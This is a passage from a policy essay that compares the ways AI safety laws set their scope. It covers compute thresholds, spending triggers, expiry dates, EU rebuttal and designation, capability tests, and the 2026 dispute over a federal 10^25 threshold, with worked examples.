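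California's legislators considered a similar power and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation so that the bill would keep up with technology, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Lawmakers then amended the bill to answer its opponents. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General instead reports to the legislature each year, according to a September 2025 Assembly analysis. The amendments also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

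The final law gives the reporting job to the Department of Technology. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the department's first recommendations on the law's definitions as due by January 1, 2027, with more due every year after. Only the legislature can act on them. If it passed a bill in September 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. In the year between the recommendation and the change, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a sixth of its earlier level, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

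The MTOPS record suggests that officials do use a power to amend, and that a figure written into a statute changes more slowly. But officials based the 2002 increase on a mistaken industry forecast, so a figure that is easy to change can still be wrong. The Commission hasn't yet changed its 10^25 threshold, and nobody knows whether it will act in time.

The main objection to letting officials change which models a law covers is that they could extend costly duties to companies the legislature never meant to cover, perhaps in the middle of a training run. But legislators can limit that power. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, an agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year, and a separate board would have had to approve each change. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the text reproduced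 by AGORA. Without a default like this, a late agency could leave a law with no threshold. Legislators could also apply each new threshold only to training runs that begin after it takes effect.

LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that legislators state the law's purpose, require periodic reviews, and choose a capable body to make updates. That body also needs expertise and information. For example, an agency that doesn't know how much compute developers use can't tell whether its compute threshold is out of date.

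A duty to review is weaker, but it gives legislators and the public an official assessment. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues expect California's early decisions, such as which companies to cover, to shape the state's approach "for years to come".

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators renew it. The expiry date in the EU's 1986 directive on satellite television made ministers reconsider the rule but didn't ensure that they chose well, since they replaced it with the HD-MAC directive.

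The law that reserved frequencies for GSM had no deadline, and it stayed in force about six years too long. The 10^26 compute threshold was meant to be temporary, but it also outlasted the presidential order that introduced it.

Letting a whole safety law expire is risky. If legislators can't agree on a replacement, dangerous models may be left without rules, and companies that dislike the law only have to block a vote. It would be better to let the compute threshold expire but keep the duties. For example, a law could set the threshold at 10^26 operations until the end of 2028 and at 10^25 afterward, unless an agency had chosen another figure by then. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to help the agency decide. The television directives expired as a whole, so they aren't evidence that this arrangement would work.

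Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This limits what officials can do, but it doesn't force anyone to reconsider the threshold.

### Triggers based on the company

A law can also cover companies instead of models. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules for frontier AI apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses in a smaller role.

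A measure based on spending includes much that a count of training operations leaves out, such as failed experiments and the computing used to run models. Spending also appears in accounts that auditors already check. If duties apply to the company's work as a whole, they also cover a leading model trained with relatively little computing, which can fall outside SB 53.

Authorities have long used size limits in business law, sometimes with discouraging results, as with the French companies that stay just below 50 employees. Companies may find it harder to hold down spending on AI research, because cutting it would likely put them behind their competitors. But they could label research as something else or move it to an affiliate, so the definition of research spending would need to cover both.

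A company trigger could also miss a dangerous model built by a small company. Supporters can reply that the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, so covering them gives everyone else some warning. Like the warning from watching the largest training runs, this helps little against dangers that defenses can't remove.

Dollar figures become outdated too. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in the third year, whether or not its models are dangerous. SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost figures for inflation, but the AI industry grows much faster than prices do.

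### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU act lets developers rebut the presumption at 10^25 and lets the Commission designate models below that threshold, so officials can correct individual mistakes in both directions without changing the threshold itself. The Commission decides whether to accept a developer's evidence. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

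Designation will probably work less well than the other correction. A developer that wants to escape the duties will bring its evidence to the Commission, but one with a dangerous model below the threshold has no such reason to come forward, so the Commission has to find the model itself. As more efficient training brings more capable models below 10^25, the law will depend increasingly on designation.

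The essay *thoughts on sb 1047* describes an early version of the bill in which a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" after determining that its model couldn't cause massive harm. Legislators later removed the exemption, and the essay argues that this made the bill more expensive without making anyone safer. But developers have a strong interest in finding their own models harmless. The EU's procedure addresses this problem fairly well because the developer has to persuade the Commission.

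A harder problem to fix is that the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. Suppose the best models of 2027 can help an amateur make a pathogen. By 2029 a new model with the same ability might be far behind the leaders, so its developer could argue that it falls outside the category, although it would be just as dangerous. The Commission would then need other grounds to cover it.

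The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so it is too early to judge how well rebuttal and designation work.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold updates itself. For example, a law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but the approach hasn't been tried in AI law. Experts suggested something similar for the MTOPS limit, but the government didn't adopt it.

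If a rule set its compute threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, one company's duties would depend on what other companies do. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be covered. If a competitor then used 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 and the older model would no longer be covered, although it had not changed. Legislators could prevent this by keeping a model covered once it has met the threshold.

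Another difficulty is that developers rarely publish their compute totals. They could report them confidentially to an agency, which would announce a new threshold once a year. That would let companies plan, but the agency would need a way to check the reports.

Legislators can also tie a rule to how well frontier models performed in a particular year. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if their developers expected them to perform as well as models above that threshold did in 2024. This was meant to account for improvements in algorithms. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match that performance two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and the bill would still have covered the model.

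This approach would create uncertainty for developers, who would have to predict a model's performance before training it and know which tests decide whether two models perform equally well. Each year, the rule would also reach smaller companies, as would any threshold tied to a fixed level of ability.

### Tests of capability

A more direct approach is to cover any model that shows certain dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define these models by the abilities that make them risky and update the definition regularly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

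If a law covers only dangerous models, somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires its developer to test it. Suppose developers release 500 general-purpose models in a year, five of them are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing all 500 would cost $100 million. Using a compute threshold to narrow the list to 40 would reduce that to $8 million, but a dangerous model below the threshold would go unnoticed.

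The regulator could spend another $4 million testing 20 of the remaining 460 models at random. If one of the 460 is dangerous, the sample has about a 4 percent chance of including it. Choosing the 20 models with the best scores on public tests would probably work better. This is roughly why LawAI, like Heim and Koessler, favors compute as an initial filter and regards capability tests as a promising addition.

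Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Because extra attempts can raise a model's score sharply, the same model could fall below a law's threshold in one test and exceed it in another. No single number could replace a set of tests, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

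The US television contest is an encouraging precedent for judging a technology by its results, though the tests took years. Dangerous abilities in AI are harder to define than a sharp picture, and a developer may improve its model before the testers finish. Capability tests are probably the best measure of what legislators care about, but they have no track record yet as the sole basis for deciding whom a law covers.

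### Several measures combined

Most proposals use more than one measure, and how many dangerous models they miss depends on whether a model has to meet all of the measures or only one. Suppose a compute test and a spending test each miss 10 percent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. A law that covers only models meeting both tests misses 19 percent of the dangerous ones, because 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) meet both. A law that covers models meeting either test misses 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1).

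If each test wrongly includes 10 percent of harmless models and the tests' errors are independent, a law that covers only models meeting both tests wrongly includes 1 percent of them, and a law that covers models meeting either test wrongly includes 19 percent. In practice the errors are related, because a cheap, efficient model from a small company can fall outside both tests, so adding tests helps less than these figures suggest.

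Over time, a law that covers only models that meet both tests will stop covering dangerous models if either threshold becomes too high, while a law that covers models that meet either test will start covering harmless ones if either threshold becomes too low.

A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines many tests to decide which companies it covers. Its tests of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending, more than 500 AI employees, and training with more than 10^26 operations or another figure set by a new state commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also need to control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission defines. Using many tests makes the law less dependent on any one figure, but officials would have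 to keep several figures current.

### California's November 2026 report

California may make thresholds matter less by giving every developer some duties. In November 2026, its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. The Governor announced it as a plan for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment.

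Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Legislators would still have to define "large" and decide how much testing a very small company can afford, since the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act suggests that a broad definition becomes harmful when the duties attached to it grow.

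The report also recommends that the state set standards for safety, security and transparency, while referring to national and international ones. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies write their own safety plans. Outside standards can keep a law up to date without a new vote if the law adopts whichever edition is current, but then the organization that writes the standard can change what California requires. A law that adopts only the 2026 edition will become outdated like any other fixed rule.

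Much would depend on the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report therefore recommends that California license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that aren't independent or competent enough, and consider having the state assign them to companies. MITI could have benefited from a similar arrangement when it asked people from ICOT's own field to judge the Fifth Generation project.

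Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, which a count of training operations doesn't show. These are recommendations, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with lawmakers on incident reporting and shutdown powers, so those recommendations may advance first.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

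In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post by David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks objected to the bill's 10^25 compute threshold and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

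Sacks repeated the criticism on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. The threshold would therefore cover less capable models, whose developers would find the costs harder to bear than large companies would.

Anthropic argues that a threshold of 10^26 misses powerful models, and its disclosure about its own models four days later supports this. Sacks's figure of 10^27 may be right for the largest training runs, but it poorly describes frontier models as a whole.

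Sacks's concern about small companies depends on whether the bill sets a minimum company size. Anthropic's framework sets one, covering developers only if they train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" that framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the bill keeps both conditions, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and an AI research budget under $1 billion a year would be exempt however much compute it used.

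With those limits, company size would do most of the work. Reaching 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier, which is little for a company that spends $1 billion on research. Anthropic's proposal would in fact be easier on some small companies than the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft. That draft uses a threshold of 10^26 but applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains. Two invented companies show the difference:

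| Company | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million in AI revenue, $300 million in research spending, model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| $2 billion in AI revenue, model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered |

Sacks has a better point when he says "eventually", because successful start-ups will pass $500 million in revenue, and so will established software companies that sell AI features. Such a company could train a modest model with 2 × 10^25 operations and face rules written for frontier models. The framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, but a rebuttal procedure like the EU's would help these companies more directly.

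Both sides have interests. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in start-ups, and he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Anthropic is large enough for either figure to affect it. A lower figure would add duties for competitors with efficient models, but it would also cover more of Anthropic's own models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that regulation must favor large companies. 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026) reports that he cited SB 53, which he said exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That overstates the exemption, since smaller developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations still have some duties under the law. But his general point is sound, because a law with a size threshold costs the largest companies more than their small competitors.

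Other critics think the bill demands too little. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and suspects Anthropic of putting its business first. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and agreed that parts of the draft could be better. This disagreement is about what the law should require, so changing the compute threshold wouldn't settle it.

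### Four scope clauses applied to four models

An invented example shows how much the choice of clause matters. The four models are all general-purpose:

- Model A is a very large transformer, trained with 8 × 10^26 operations by a company that spends $6 billion a year on AI research.
- Model B is an efficient model from another large company, which spends $3 billion a year. It took 6 × 10^25 operations and is nearly as capable as A.
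- Model C is a small distilled model from a company that spends $20 million a year. It took 4 × 10^24 operations, including the generation of its training text.
- Model D is a start-up's looped network. It took 2 × 10^25 operations, and the start-up spends $60 million a year.

Suppose models A, B and C can all give an amateur serious help with a cyberattack, while model D can't and is well behind the leading models. The spending clause covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

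| Scope clause | A: very large transformer | B: efficient model, large company | C: small distilled model | D: start-up's looped model | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations alone | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Each model's training total, counted in the same way |
| 10^25 with rebuttal and designation | Covered | Covered | Only if the regulator designates it | Covered until its developer rebuts the presumption | Training totals, how capable the disputed models are, and which models below the threshold deserve attention |
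| Company spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | What each company and its affiliates spend on AI |
| Capability test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Reliable test results for all four models |

The threshold of 10^26 covers one of the three dangerous models. The spending clause covers two, and the regulator needs little more than the companies' accounts to apply it. Only the capability test is sure to identify C, provided somebody tests a small model from an obscure company. The EU-style clause can also cover C, but only if the regulator already suspects it. That clause also creates some extra work for D's developer before release.

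Anthropic's combined rule would give the same results as the spending clause. If A's developer had made the distilled model, both would cover that company, though a rule that requires tests only for models above 10^25 operations still wouldn't require testing the distilled model. If D's developer made a dangerous model next year on the same budget, the spending clause would not cover it, but the EU-style clause would if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

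The results depend on the models chosen. With ten harmless models like D and none like C, the capability test would look like an expensive way to get the same answer as the company accounts. A legislature choosing between these clauses therefore needs an estimate of how often small developers produce dangerous models. California's legislators judged in 2025 that dangerous models from small developers were a problem for the future, and the Department of Technology can check in its first review whether that is still true.
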